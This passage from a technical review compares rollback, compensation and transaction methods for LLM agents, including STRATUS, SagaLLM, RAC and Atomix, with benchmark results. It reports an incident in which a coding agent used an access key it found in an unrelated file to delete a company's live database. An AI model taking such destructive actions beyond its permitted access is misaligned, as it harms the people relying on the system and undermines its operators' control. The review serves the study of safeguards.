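A repair counts as successful when the original alert has cleared, test requests succeed, and every component is healthy. Any one of these checks can mislead on its own. In another benchmark problem, a program was running the wrong executable file. Every component looked healthy, but 115 of 117 requests failed. After the agent corrected the file, all 120 requests in the next test succeeded.

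If any check fails, STRATUS undoes the attempt and retries, up to nine times. With GPT-4o, it retried at least once on more than 80% of the problems in one benchmark, and at least five times on more than 30%. The four problems it never solved took an average of 26 minutes each, compared with eight minutes for those it solved, so much of the time was spent on unsuccessful retries.

### What the undo contributed

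Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab and 18 from ITBench, two benchmarks that inject faults into running test services. AIOpsLab supplied three agents for comparison: its own, Flash, and ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and acting in a single loop. For ITBench's own agent they took the published score. These are the results with GPT-4o, including two versions of STRATUS with parts removed:

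| Benchmark and system | Problems repaired | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab: ReAct | 3 of 13 | 46 s | $0.11 |
| AIOpsLab: Flash | 5 of 13 | 154 s | $0.15 |
| AIOpsLab: its own agent | 6 of 13 | 223 s | $0.21 |
| AIOpsLab: STRATUS | 9 of 13 | 812 s | $0.88 |
| AIOpsLab: STRATUS, retries without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 s | $0.93 |
| AIOpsLab: STRATUS, no retries | 2 of 13 | 73 s | $0.16 |
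| ITBench: its own agent | 9.2% | 252 s | Unknown |
| ITBench: STRATUS | 9 of 18 | 1,721 s | $6.11 |
| ITBench: STRATUS, retries without undo | 9 of 18 | 1,712 s | $5.13 |
| ITBench: STRATUS, no retries | 2 of 18 | 267 s | $0.72 |

The paper claims at least 1.5 times the success of earlier agents. On AIOpsLab, that means nine repairs against six with GPT-4o, and three against two with Llama 3.3. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. STRATUS also took almost four times as long as AIOpsLab's own agent and cost about four times as much. The hotel failure alone cost $6.70, more than the other 12 problems together. Using a cheaper model didn't always save money. On ITBench, GPT-4o-mini repaired only 19% of problems and needed so many steps that it cost $9.38 per problem.

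The ITBench result is weaker evidence, although it looks stronger because STRATUS scored more than five times as high as the benchmark's own agent. STRATUS repaired nine of the 18 problems, eight of them by restarting the failing programs one by one, which cleared the injected fault. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may not work on a real fault, such as a wrong setting or a broken disk.

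The versions of STRATUS with parts removed are more informative, because they keep the specialist agents and vary the rollback. On AIOpsLab, retries without undo raised the number of repairs from two to three, and adding undo raised it to nine. Without undo, each new attempt started from the state the last one had left. The hotel site's second attempt, for example, would have started with the faulty storage class still in place. Undo also saved time, since the version without it kept retrying from damaged states.

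On ITBench, undo did not change the success rate and added almost a dollar to the cost of each problem. Many failed attempts did no lasting damage. About 15% of the agent's actions deleted program copies that Kubernetes recreates automatically, and another 44% of the commands that changed the system were obvious mistakes, such as a made-up file name, which the next attempt corrected. So rollback is worth the cost when a failed attempt makes the next one harder.

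Specialisation alone doesn't explain STRATUS's lead, because with no retries it repaired fewer problems than any of the three AIOpsLab baselines. Its scores on read-only tasks support this. With GPT-4o, STRATUS detected 29 of 32 conditions correctly, against 28 for ReAct. It located 51% of faults, against 47% for AIOpsLab's own agent, and identified nine of 26 causes, against that agent's ten. STRATUS had a large lead only where undo-and-retry could help. However, Chen and colleagues didn't directly test the contribution of specialisation by giving a monolithic agent the same undo tool and retries.

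The detection score is also weaker than it looks, because all three misses were systems with no injected fault. An agent that reported a failure every time would have scored the same. In production, such an agent would trigger the mitigation agent on healthy services.

STRATUS's lead on AIOpsLab also depends on the model's temperature setting. Chen and colleagues ran the main tests at temperature 0, which makes a model's output as predictable as possible, and STRATUS repaired 69% of the problems. At four higher temperatures, it repaired between 33% and 56%, with no steady trend.

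### A test with newer models

GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 date from 2024 and are several generations old. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark by some of the same researchers, gives a better idea of how the design performs with stronger models. It ran STRATUS and the general coding agents Claude Code and Codex on 90 problems, three times each. STRATUS and Claude Code both used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The benchmark tested each agent with and without "noise", meaning brief, unrelated disturbances such as a program that crashes and recovers by itself.

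| Agent and model | Repaired (quiet / noise) | Diagnosed and repaired (quiet / noise) | Tokens per run (quiet / noise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% | 0.81 / 0.46 million |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% | 1.47 / 1.71 million |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% | 1.98 / 1.88 million |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% | 0.41 / 0.44 million |

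In a quiet system, STRATUS repaired slightly more failures than Claude Code and used just over half as many tokens. Clark and colleagues credit its repair rate to undo-and-retry, though they didn't test a version without it. Their retry figures fit that explanation. STRATUS averaged 1.9 attempts when its diagnosis was right and 3.8 when it was wrong, and it still repaired 62% of the failures it misdiagnosed.

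The STRATUS paper attributes the token savings to software that filters logs and request records before the model sees them. A single agent could use the same filter, so the savings aren't clearly a benefit of having several agents.

With noise, Claude Code repaired 76% of failures and STRATUS 61%. STRATUS often ran into the 30-minute time limit, and its attempts after a wrong diagnosis fell from 3.8 to 1.6. Trying fixes and undoing them is slow, and it can't help much when there is time for only one or two attempts. STRATUS's token count under noise was therefore low partly because it ran out of time before finishing.

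The results also depended on the type of failure. On the 34 problems from AIOpsLab and ITBench, the benchmarks used in the original paper, STRATUS repaired 83% in a quiet system and Claude Code 72%. On the 13 problems new to SREGym, such as disk errors and self-sustaining overloads, STRATUS repaired 59% and Claude Code 74%. With one capable model, a specialised team with an undo agent was no more reliable overall than a general coding agent.

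Rollback didn't make up for a weak model. When STRATUS with Kimi K2.5 misdiagnosed failures in a quiet system, it repaired only 22% of them. Undoing a bad attempt gives the model a clean start, but the model still has to produce a better plan.

All of these tests used small systems. The largest application in SREGym has 40 component services, while big companies run thousands. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research on these systems' reliability, recommends rollback of agent actions but finds that the evidence for its recommended practices comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

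### Harm that the rule misses

The rule's reliability depends on how it measures severity. Because the formula counts alerts, an attempt that clears two minor alerts but causes one serious one can reduce severity and commit. Similarly, the ITBench restarts cleared the alerts whether or not anyone had fixed the underlying defect. The undo agent can also reverse a good repair if an unrelated machine fails during it and severity rises.

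That example also violates the proof's assumption that the system stays the same while agents only read. In a live service, traffic surges, hardware breaks and human engineers make changes. The guarantee can therefore cover only harm that the agents cause. The lock stops two STRATUS agents from making changes at once, but it doesn't apply to human engineers.

Having a single writer also slows repairs when several parts of a service fail together. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) proposes repairing them in parallel. In its design, agents can express only seven types of action, and software checks each plan for conflicts before running it. Atomix addresses a similar problem with commit rules for agents that act at the same time.

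Some repairs cause harm only after they are committed. Clark and colleagues created one failure using a program that waits 50 milliseconds for a reply and then retries up to 30 times. Under heavy traffic, a brief strain on the processors is enough to make every request time out, and the retries keep the system overloaded after the strain has passed. A repair that introduced such a setting when traffic was low could pass all three checks and still cause an outage when traffic rose. Chen and colleagues suggest that their rule protects against such hidden side effects, but it removes them only when an attempt fails for some other reason and the undo agent reverses everything, so the side effects of a successful attempt remain.

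The record of changes can also be incomplete. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests recovery separately from ordinary task skill, reports severe duplicate side effects when a tool carries out an action but its confirmation is lost. An undo system that recorded changes only after confirmation would miss such an action and leave it in place.

Finally, restoring a program's settings doesn't undo what the program did in the meantime. Suppose an attempted repair connects the hotel site to the wrong database for four minutes. The undo agent can reconnect the right one, but customers may already have booked rooms that don't exist and received confirmations by email. Chen and colleagues concede that data inside applications and effects on the outside world may need compensation that their undo agent doesn't provide. Here, someone would have to cancel the bookings and write to the guests.

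## Reversing a chain of bookings: SagaLLM

Cancelling the hotel guests' bookings would be compensation, and database researchers worked out rules for it in the 1980s. A database transaction that runs for hours can hold data that shorter transactions need. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting such a transaction into a sequence of small ones, called a saga, so that other users' transactions can run in between. The database guarantees that either every small transaction succeeds or compensating transactions make up for the partial result.

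Let Tᵢ be the i-th small transaction and Cᵢ its compensation. If step j fails, the whole run is

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁

Step j itself needs no compensation because it never took effect.

Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply this pattern to LLM agents. In their example, agents book a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a budget of $5,000. The last column below adds one plausible set of dependencies:

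| Step | Booking | Compensation | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flight to Berlin | Cancel and pay the airline's fee | Nothing |
| 2 | Hotel in Berlin | Cancel under the hotel's policy | Arrival of the flight |
| 3 | Train to Cologne | Cancel under the railway's policy | End of the Berlin stay |
| 4 | Hotel in Cologne | Cancel under the hotel's policy | Arrival of the train |
| 5 | Flight home | Cancel and pay the airline's fee | End of the Cologne stay |

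If the Cologne hotel is full, step 4 fails. The system then cancels the train, the Berlin hotel and the flight, in that order, so that no remaining booking depends on a cancelled one. Microsoft points out that exact reverse order isn't always necessary and that some compensations can run in parallel. Here, the system could probably cancel the train and the Berlin hotel at the same time.

In *ACTA*, a formal analysis of sagas, Chrysanthis and Ramamritham (1992) describe compensation as undoing a step's effects only "from a semantic point of view". If the airline keeps $200 and the railway $30, the traveller has no trip and $4,770 left, and any new plan has to fit that smaller budget. Chang and Geng therefore overstate the result when they describe a compensated workflow as returning to its original state.

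### What SagaLLM records and checks

Cancelling three good bookings because one hotel is full is wasteful. SagaLLM tries to avoid this by keeping three records outside the agents' contexts:

- **Application state** holds the facts of the job, such as travel dates and existing bookings.
- **Operation state** holds each operation's inputs, outputs and status, the LLM's reasons for it, and how to reverse it.
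- **Dependency state** holds which operations depend on which others, and under what conditions.

An agent that booked a hotel forty steps ago may no longer have the confirmation number in its context, but the operation record still contains it.

The dependency state is a graph of triples (oᵢ, oⱼ, cᵢⱼ), each meaning that operation oⱼ depends on oᵢ under condition cᵢⱼ. After a failure, SagaLLM follows the graph to find the smallest set of affected operations. Suppose the airline moves the outbound flight from Monday to Tuesday when all five bookings are in place. The Berlin hotel booking has to change, but Friday's train still leaves when the Berlin stay ends, so its condition holds and the rest of the trip can stay as booked. DART, discussed later, focuses on preserving work in this way. Chang and Geng also state the classical rule that a failure at step j reverses every earlier step, but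 they don't explain when each rule applies.

Separate validation agents check each step's output before other agents rely on it. For example, they check that the hotel nights cover the whole stay and that the total is under $5,000. If an output fails badly, the system compensates for the completed steps and sends an error report back to the planning agent. The user approves the revised plan before any new booking. The validators are separate because models lose track of facts in long contexts. In one experiment, SagaLLM uses one validator for travel and another for cooking, each with a context of under 1,000 tokens.

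Chang and Geng also cite Gödel's incompleteness theorems as a reason why an LLM can't reliably check its own work. Those theorems concern what a formal system can prove about itself, which has little to do with whether a model notices that a shop has closed. If they did apply, they would apply equally to a validator that is also an LLM. The argument from long contexts is better, but it only supports giving each check a short, fresh context, and a monolithic agent's work could be checked the same way. The published version weakens even this argument, because it puts a single global validator in charge and gives it access to the full transaction history.

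### The guarantees it gives up

Ordinary database transactions come with four guarantees, known as ACID. Atomicity means that either all of a transaction's changes take effect or none do. Consistency means that rules such as "spending never exceeds the budget" still hold afterwards. Isolation means that transactions running at the same time produce the same result as if they had run one after another. Durability means that finished work survives a crash. SagaLLM relaxes atomicity and isolation for the workflow as a whole and relies on them only within each step.

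Without atomicity, a half-booked trip exists for a while. The loss of isolation is harder to notice. Suppose two employees' workflows both try to book the last $120 room in a Berlin hotel. The first workflow gets it, so the second books a $210 room elsewhere. Then the first workflow's train booking fails, and it cancels the $120 room. If the workflows had run one after the other, in either order, the second employee would have got the cheaper room. The company has paid $90 extra because of a trip that never happened, and no compensation corrects this.

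According to the published paper, however, agents running at the same time always reach a result they could have reached by running one after another in some order. The saga pattern can't guarantee this because, as Chrysanthis and Ramamritham explain, a saga isolates only its individual steps. Two-phase commit, in which services commit only after every one has confirmed that it can, offers stronger guarantees. Chang and Geng decided against it because it requires more coordination and can leave agents stuck waiting.

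### The wedding and Thanksgiving experiments

In their preprint, Chang and Geng compare SagaLLM with four models working alone: Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1. They use four scheduling problems from REALM-Bench, their own planning benchmark. The tests ran between 12 and 17 March 2025 and involved no real or simulated bookings.

In the Thanksgiving problem, a family of five has to be at home near Boston for dinner at 6 p.m. The turkey needs four hours, someone must watch the oven, and two relatives need lifts. Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o both produced workable schedules, although they left out time to collect luggage. James then reports that he will land at 4 p.m. instead of 1. The family can still make dinner if Sarah watches the oven, James drives himself home, and Michael, who arrives at 3, collects the other two. He can pick up Emily from the airport at 4 and Grandma at 5, and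 be back by 5:30.

Claude 3.7's revised plan broke four of the stated conditions. It left the oven unattended, halved the one-hour drive between home and the airport, cut the side dishes from two hours to 90 minutes and moved dinner to 6:30. OpenAI's o1 met every condition, but added half an hour to James's drive for traffic that nobody had mentioned.

In the wedding problem, a group of friends has to fetch two people from the airport, pick up a gift, collect clothes from a tailor who closes at 2 p.m., and reach the venue for photographs at 3. At 1 p.m., an accident near the airport triples travel times to and from it. By then, Pat has been driving the two passengers away from the airport for ten minutes. Claude 3.7 acknowledged the accident but did not lengthen the drive. DeepSeek R1 lost track of Pat's first trip, sent Pat to the airport again and got the group to the venue at 3:55. GPT-4o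 made similar mistakes.

SagaLLM's remedy is to record how much of a journey is complete and apply the delay only to the remainder:

new journey time = elapsed time + M × remaining time

where M is the delay factor, here 3. The drive to the venue normally takes 40 minutes, so Pat's takes 10 + 3 × 30 = 100 minutes and ends at 2:30. OpenAI's o1 reached the same figure without SagaLLM. It sent another driver, Chris, to the tailor and the gift shop, and had everyone at the venue by 2:40.

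Chang and Geng write that only SagaLLM handled the alert correctly, yet they also call o1's plan feasible. They fault o1 for not first determining whether Pat had already passed the accident. The problem doesn't specify where the accident is, so SagaLLM couldn't have determined this either.

The preprint doesn't give the number of runs or any success rates. It explains how SagaLLM would handle each disruption but doesn't include a complete schedule that SagaLLM produced. A summary table rates SagaLLM's consistency as "guaranteed", based on these few worked scenarios. The scenarios show real mistakes by the models, but they don't show how often SagaLLM would have prevented them.

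### Finding the reversing action

In a classical saga, a programmer writes each compensation in advance. SagaLLM has an LLM generate them, which Chang and Geng consider an advantage because developers no longer have to write them for every application. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) object that the LLM may hallucinate the reversing action or its inputs. For example, a model cancelling a flight might supply the flight number instead of the confirmation number from the booking. Chang and Geng themselves later warn, in *Mnemosyne* (Chang, Geng and Chang, 2026), that a generated action can be correctly formatted but out of date, infeasible or in conflict with other actions.

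RAC wraps code around an existing agent's tools:

1. The code logs each tool call before running it, and logs the result afterwards.
2. If the call fails, the code retries when the error looks temporary. If that doesn't help, it asks an LLM for an alternative tool.
3. If that fails too, the code reads the log and runs the compensation for each completed action, latest first.
4. It adds a report of what happened to the agent's context, and the agent continues from there.

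The developer can specify the compensation for each tool, or the tool's maker can state once, in the tool's description, that "cancel_flight" reverses "book_flight". RAC queries an LLM only if neither has done so. The log records the order of events, so nobody has to predict which route the agent will take.

Perera and colleagues added RAC to a single agent and compared it with the same agent without RAC, which separates the effect of recovery from the effect of having several agents. They also ran SagaLLM. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, all three systems solved the wedding and Thanksgiving problems in all three runs of each. Even the plain agent had no need of SagaLLM here, and SagaLLM cost far more:

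| Problem | Plain agent | SagaLLM | Agent with RAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding | 11,000 tokens, 17 s | 250,000 tokens, 646 s | 10,000 tokens, 15 s |
| Thanksgiving | 6,000 tokens, 17 s | 238,000 tokens, 579 s | 9,000 tokens, 15 s |
| Wedding, traffic alert | 6,000 tokens, 17 s | 56,000 tokens, 463 s | 33,000 tokens, 32 s |
| Thanksgiving, late flight | 24,000 tokens, 28 s | 52,000 tokens, 106 s | 9,000 tokens, 14 s |

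SagaLLM averaged 137 compensations on the ordinary Thanksgiving problem, in which nothing goes wrong. Perera and colleagues explain that the system's global validator sometimes found faults in the plan or the generated code and triggered replanning. The success figures for this problem are uncertain because another table in the paper gives SagaLLM two successes out of three and RAC one, with the same model.

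On τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, SagaLLM and RAC both succeeded on at least 97% of tasks in each of three industries. But passing the customer to a human can also count as success. In telecoms, the only industry for which the benchmark reports completed tasks separately, RAC completed 99% and SagaLLM 2%.

Perera and colleagues then added three tasks with failures that the task description doesn't mention. In the first two, a machine in a job schedule breaks down, either briefly or for good. In the third, the agent books flights for three people, the last booking always fails, and the agent has to cancel the other two. The table gives successes out of three, first with Gemini 2.5 Flash and then with the stronger GPT-5.4:

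| Task | Plain agent | Agent with recovery instructions in its prompt | SagaLLM | Agent with RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief breakdown | 0 / 0 | 3 / 3 | 1 / 1 | 3 / 3 |
| Permanent breakdown | 0 / 3 | 0 / 3 | 2 / 0 | 3 / 3 |
| Failed third flight | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 2 / 0 |

With Gemini, RAC raised a single agent's total from zero to eight out of nine. The sample is small, but this is good evidence that recovery can help without dividing the work among step agents. With GPT-5.4, RAC and recovery instructions in the prompt each scored six out of nine.

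RAC failed four of its six runs on the flight task, which is close to a textbook saga. With Gemini, it averaged 15 compensations where two would have been enough. Perera and colleagues attribute the worse results with GPT-5.4 to hallucination. In these runs, RAC relied on an LLM to find the compensations, as SagaLLM does. Perera and colleagues also tested a version with handwritten compensations, but not on the flight task, and on the other tasks it succeeded as often as the LLM-based version. Their argument for handwritten compensations is good, but their results, which mostly concern the overhead of replanning, don't yet confirm it.

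In an extra run of the permanent breakdown with no limits set, SagaLLM went through ten rounds of planning, about 34,000 unnecessary compensations and five million tokens before it gave up. However, Perera and colleagues couldn't get SagaLLM's released code to work and got no reply from its developers, so they repaired it themselves. Some of its failures may come from those repairs.

RAC is also cruder than SagaLLM in that it always rolls back everything. If one compensation fails, the published pseudocode stops and reports the error without trying the rest, so if a railway refused a cancellation, the traveller would be left with the hotel and flight bookings as well. When RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no effects to reverse, which is correct for a search but wrong for an email. Perera and colleagues chose this default because raising an error would block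 many harmless tools, such as one that prints text.

### Permission to compensate

An agent needs permission to run a compensation, and under narrow permissions like those described earlier, an agent that is allowed to book hotels may not be allowed to cancel the bookings. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes making compensation part of the policy, so that a rule permitting an action under some condition also permits its compensation if the condition later stops holding.

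Suppose an agent may book a trip while a manager's approval stands, and the manager withdraws it after the agent has booked the flight and the hotel. A simple permission check would then refuse every action connected with the trip, including the cancellations, and the company would keep paying for a trip it no longer wants. Under Tallam's rule, the withdrawal itself permits the agent to cancel the bookings.

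This permission should cover only that booking, or an agent that booked one room could cancel a colleague's. It should probably also have a price limit, since cancelling a non-refundable $900 flight loses the $900. Tallam requires the authorisation of each action with side effects to include an explicit instruction for compensating it, and both limits would fit naturally there.

Tallam built and tested the software that decides permissions, but reports no tests of rollback or compensation. Compensation among agents working at the same time remains an open problem in the proposal. The architecture is better designed than RAC for tools that have no compensation. It classifies actions beforehand as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable, and requires explicit authorisation before running a non-compensable action, such as sending an email or making a bank transfer.

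## Holding back actions that cannot be undone: Atomix

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* draws on the account of the founder, Jer Crane. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test copy of the software when it had a problem with its login details. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, using an access key it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database. Rental firms lost reservations, and some couldn't find records for customers who had come to collect cars. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

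Railway later recovered the data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's explanation of why the deletion was so easy. The key gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also issues keys for a single project. Deletions through Railway's API also took effect immediately, while users of its website had 48 hours to undo a deletion. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to all deletions.

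The incident shows why agents need limits and a way to recover, though it involved only one agent and so isn't evidence against orchestrated teams. A key with narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion, and the delay would have made it reversible. Email servers and banks rarely offer such a delay, so a workflow that uses them has to hold back irreversible actions itself.

### Three ways to run a tool call

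*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sits between agents and their tools and holds back actions that cannot be undone. It separates running an action from accepting it as final. Most agent frameworks treat an action as final once the tool returns a result, so if a later step fails, the earlier ones have already changed the outside world.

Each tool needs an adapter, a short piece of code in which a developer states what the tool reads or changes and which class its effects belong to:

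| Class | Example | When the tool runs | What happens on an abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Reserving a hotel room | At once | Atomix runs the compensation |
| Bufferable | Writing a local file | At commit | Atomix discards the staged change |
| Irreversible | Sending an email | At commit | Atomix drops the call |

Tallam's proposal, described earlier, sorts actions in a similar way. Reversible actions run immediately, so the agent works with real prices and confirmation numbers. For an email, which cannot be undone, it gets only an acknowledgment that the message is queued.

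An agent can usually carry on without knowing that an email has gone out, but a queued payment can hold up later steps. In the invoice workflow, the reporting agent needs the bank's receipt, which doesn't exist until the payment commits. The developer would therefore have to end one transaction with the payment and start another for the report.

### Open, seal, commit or abort

While a transaction is open, agents call their tools, and Atomix records every resource they read and every effect they cause or request. Once all calls have finished, the orchestrator seals the transaction, which freezes this record. If an agent then tries to add anything, Atomix rejects the addition and aborts the transaction. Without sealing, an agent could request a rental car for a trip after Atomix had already checked the trip and sent the confirmation email.

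A sealed transaction has to pass up to three checks before it commits:

1. Earlier work on the same resources has finished. If it hasn't, the transaction waits.
2. Nothing that the agents read has changed since they read it. If something has, Atomix aborts the transaction and tries again with the new data.
3. The result satisfies any extra test that the developer has supplied. If it doesn't, Atomix aborts the transaction.

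The first check relies on numbers called epochs, which put the work in order. Each tool call gets a higher epoch than the call before, and a transaction's epoch, e(T), is the highest among its reads and effects. Each resource r also has a number, its frontier. The orchestrator may raise a frontier to e only after every transaction that touches r and has an epoch below e has committed or aborted. Transaction T can commit only when

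frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T read or changed.

Suppose an agent reserves a flight (epoch 11), a hotel (12) and a rental car (13), then asks to send a confirmation email (14). The transaction's epoch is 14. Another agent started earlier on a change to the same traveller's hotel stay, in a transaction with epoch 9, and hasn't finished:

| Resource | State | Frontier | At least 14? |
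|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | Reserved | 14 | Yes |
| Hotel stay | Reserved | 9 | No |
| Rental car | Reserved | 14 | Yes |
| Mailbox | Email held back | 14 | Yes |

The email has to wait for the other agent's transaction. If that transaction aborts, the orchestrator can raise the hotel's frontier to 14. Atomix then sends the email and accepts the three reservations as final. If the other agent commits new hotel dates instead, the booking agent's plan is based on the old ones. Atomix cancels the car, the hotel and the flight, discards the email and starts again. The cancellations may cost money, but the traveller never receives a confirmation of the wrong trip. A plain saga would have sent the email when it reached that step, and could then only have sent a correction.

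A sealed transaction waits only for transactions with lower epochs, so two sealed transactions can never wait for each other. An agent that hangs can still delay the transactions behind it until the orchestrator stops waiting for it.

The rules also leave a gap for reversible actions, because other people can see these before the commit. Atomix wouldn't have helped the employee who lost the $120 hotel room to a trip that was later cancelled, because its check for outdated reads counts only committed changes and the cancelled trip never committed.

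### Agents that change the same thing

Frontiers matter when several agents work at the same time. A monolithic agent that takes one step at a time doesn't overwrite its own work in this way, so these conflicts are one drawback of running step agents in parallel.

*Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027) gives an example in which a team of agents removes an outdated argument from Django, a framework for building websites. One agent changes the central definition, and three others then update the code that uses it. Two of the three also edit the same test file, so one edit can hide the other. One of them also relies on a stored value that the first agent has deleted. Each agent completes its own task, but the combined code fails its tests. The orchestrator put the tasks in the right order but didn't track what each one read and wrote.

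Mraz and colleagues ran this job with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and averaged five runs. Doing the tasks one at a time produced no errors. Running them in parallel, in the planned order, cut the time by about 40% but caused conflicts. They then gave the failed plan back to the planner, which found the missing dependencies. The corrected plan succeeded and used about as many tokens as working sequentially. It was 1.23 times as fast, a time saving of 19%, or about half of what the parallel run had saved before the conflicts were fixed.

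A common remedy is a lock, which stops other agents from using a resource while one agent has it. If an agent locks a customer's order only during each tool call, the lock is open while the agent thinks, and another agent can change the order between the reading and the writing. Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with agents that tried to cancel an order or change its delivery address. Each agent read the order, called GPT-4o-mini and then wrote its change:

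| Control | Conflicts per run, 4 agents | Conflicts per run, 8 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 7 |
| Lock during each call | 3 | 7 |
| Lock during the whole workflow | 0 | 0 |
| Check for changes before writing | 0 | 0 |
| Atomix | 0 | 0 |

Four agents produced three conflicts and eight produced seven, which suggests that every agent after the first acted on outdated information. Holding a lock during each call made no difference.

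Locking the whole workflow prevents the conflicts but delays agents whose work is unrelated. In a simulation with 64 agents working on separate orders, a global lock made each task wait 2.4 seconds on average. Atomix caused no wait because each order has its own frontier.

Checking for changes before writing is also safe, but it rejected three writes per run with four agents and seven with eight. Mohammadi and colleagues treat these rejections as a drawback and report none for Atomix. The difference is smaller than it seems, because Atomix also aborts and repeats a transaction whose data has changed. The paper's claim of zero waiting doesn't hold in a harder test with GPT-4o-mini, where Atomix waited 635 milliseconds per run, compared with 1,651 for the workflow lock.

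### Recovery from injected faults

Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on the retail tasks of τ-bench, a predecessor of the customer-service benchmark that Perera and colleagues used to test RAC. GPT-4.1 handled the tasks while software made tool calls fail at random. Some calls failed before the tool ran, and in others the tool ran but the confirmation was lost. The software also caused timeouts, duplicate deliveries and failed compensations. A task counted as a clean success only if it left no duplicates, stray effects or unfinished compensations.

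These are the rates of clean success by the chance of a fault in each call:

| Method | No faults (10 tasks) | 10% (30 tasks) | 30% (30 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 60% | 73% | 57% |
| Checkpoint replay | 60% | 63% | 53% |
| Saga | 60% | 37% | 7% |
| Check before writing | 60% | 23% | 7% |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 60% | 40% | 3% |
| Lock, log and roll back | 60% | 33% | 3% |
| Atomix without frontiers | 60% | 30% | 3% |
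| No protection | 50% | 27% | 0% |

Checkpoint replay restores the workflow's saved state and reruns the workflow from there. Under try-confirm-cancel, each tool makes a provisional change, then confirms or cancels it.

At a 30% fault rate, a task with ten calls has less than a 3% chance of finishing without a fault (0.7¹⁰), so a method that recovers badly will fail almost every task. Atomix and checkpoint replay both stayed close to their fault-free scores. Atomix solved 17 of the 30 tasks and checkpoint replay solved 16, a statistical tie. The two were also tied in a larger test at a 10% fault rate, with 114 runs each.

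In the table, removing frontiers cut the score at the 30% rate from 57% to 3%. This is puzzling because the tasks ran mostly one call at a time, so frontiers had little to protect. Some other difference between the two versions may explain the drop.

It is also unclear which faults Atomix handles better than the other methods. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute its lead to calls that run but whose confirmation is lost. On τ-bench, at a 10% fault rate, Atomix scored 63% and the saga 43% with lost confirmations, while neither had an advantage with duplicate deliveries. But on a simulated workload with a 30% fault rate, both scored 98% with lost confirmations, while Atomix scored 100% and the saga 17% with duplicate deliveries.

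The size of the benefit depends on whether faults are scattered or clustered. Real faults often come in clusters, for example when a service is down for a minute. When Mohammadi and colleagues injected faults in runs of three, at an overall rate of about 12%, Atomix solved 20 of 30 tasks, compared with 18 for an agent with no protection. They describe the fault rate as a stress test and don't claim that real tools fail this often. The results therefore show how the methods rank under heavy, scattered faults, but not how much a company would gain.

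Even the ranking partly depends on the benchmark. On web tasks at the 30% rate, the method that locks, logs and rolls back scored 48%, not far behind Atomix at 57%, but it scored only 3% on τ-bench. Mohammadi and colleagues also wrote their own versions of all the rival methods for the comparison, so a mature commercial product might do better.

### Emails that should never go out

Checkpoint replay looks as good as Atomix until an action cannot be undone. To test irreversible actions, Mohammadi and colleagues had agents request emails in transactions that were bound to abort. They did this 100 times for each of five causes: a failed tool, a timeout, outdated data, a failed check written by the developer, and a plan that lost to a rival plan. They also ran 500 transactions in which the email was valid. Every method delivered all 500 valid emails, so none avoided mistakes by blocking every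 email.

| Method | Invalid emails sent, of 500 | Lines of code per tool |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 | 17 |
| Lock, log and roll back | 0 | About 30 |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 0 | About 50 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 | Not applicable |
| Atomix, email labelled wrongly | 300 | Not reported |
| Saga | 400 | About 30 |
| No protection | 500 | Not reported |

Checkpoint replay failed after tool failures and timeouts, when it repeated calls that had already sent an email. The saga failed in every case except the veto, because a compensating action cannot recall a sent email.

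Atomix's perfect score is expected from its design, because it holds each email until the transaction commits and never sends it if the transaction doesn't commit. Two older methods did equally well once someone had written the code to hold the email back. The test is therefore good evidence that holding emails until the commit works, whichever software does it. Atomix's own advantage is that developers describe every tool in the same short form.

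Holding back actions also lets an orchestrator try several plans at once, each in its own transaction, and keep the best. In 200 trials with four plans each, Atomix sent no emails from losing plans, while the saga sent 600, one for each losing plan.

Mohammadi and colleagues also combined these problems in one simulated test, in which four agents competed for two orders, tools failed and each change required an irreversible confirmation. At a 10% fault rate, Atomix completed 84% of runs cleanly, compared with 82% for checking before writing, 81% for the workflow lock and 79% for try-confirm-cancel. These differences from Atomix could be due to chance. At a 30% fault rate, these four methods fell to between 62% and 65%, while the saga and checkpoint replay completed about 25% cleanly.

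A single agent that handled every step could use the same adapters and the same gate for emails, so none of these results depends on giving each step to a specialist.

### What Atomix takes on trust

Atomix enforces the labels in its adapters without checking that they are right. Mohammadi and colleagues introduced one kind of mistake at a time and ran 200 trials of each:

| Mistake in the adapter | Result in 200 trials |
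|---|---|
| Lists more resources than the tool touches | No errors, but agents wait more |
| Lists too few resources | 66 conflicting changes |
| Gives an irreversible action the wrong class | 17 irreversible actions released |
| Leaves out the compensation | 35 effects left in place, with an alert |

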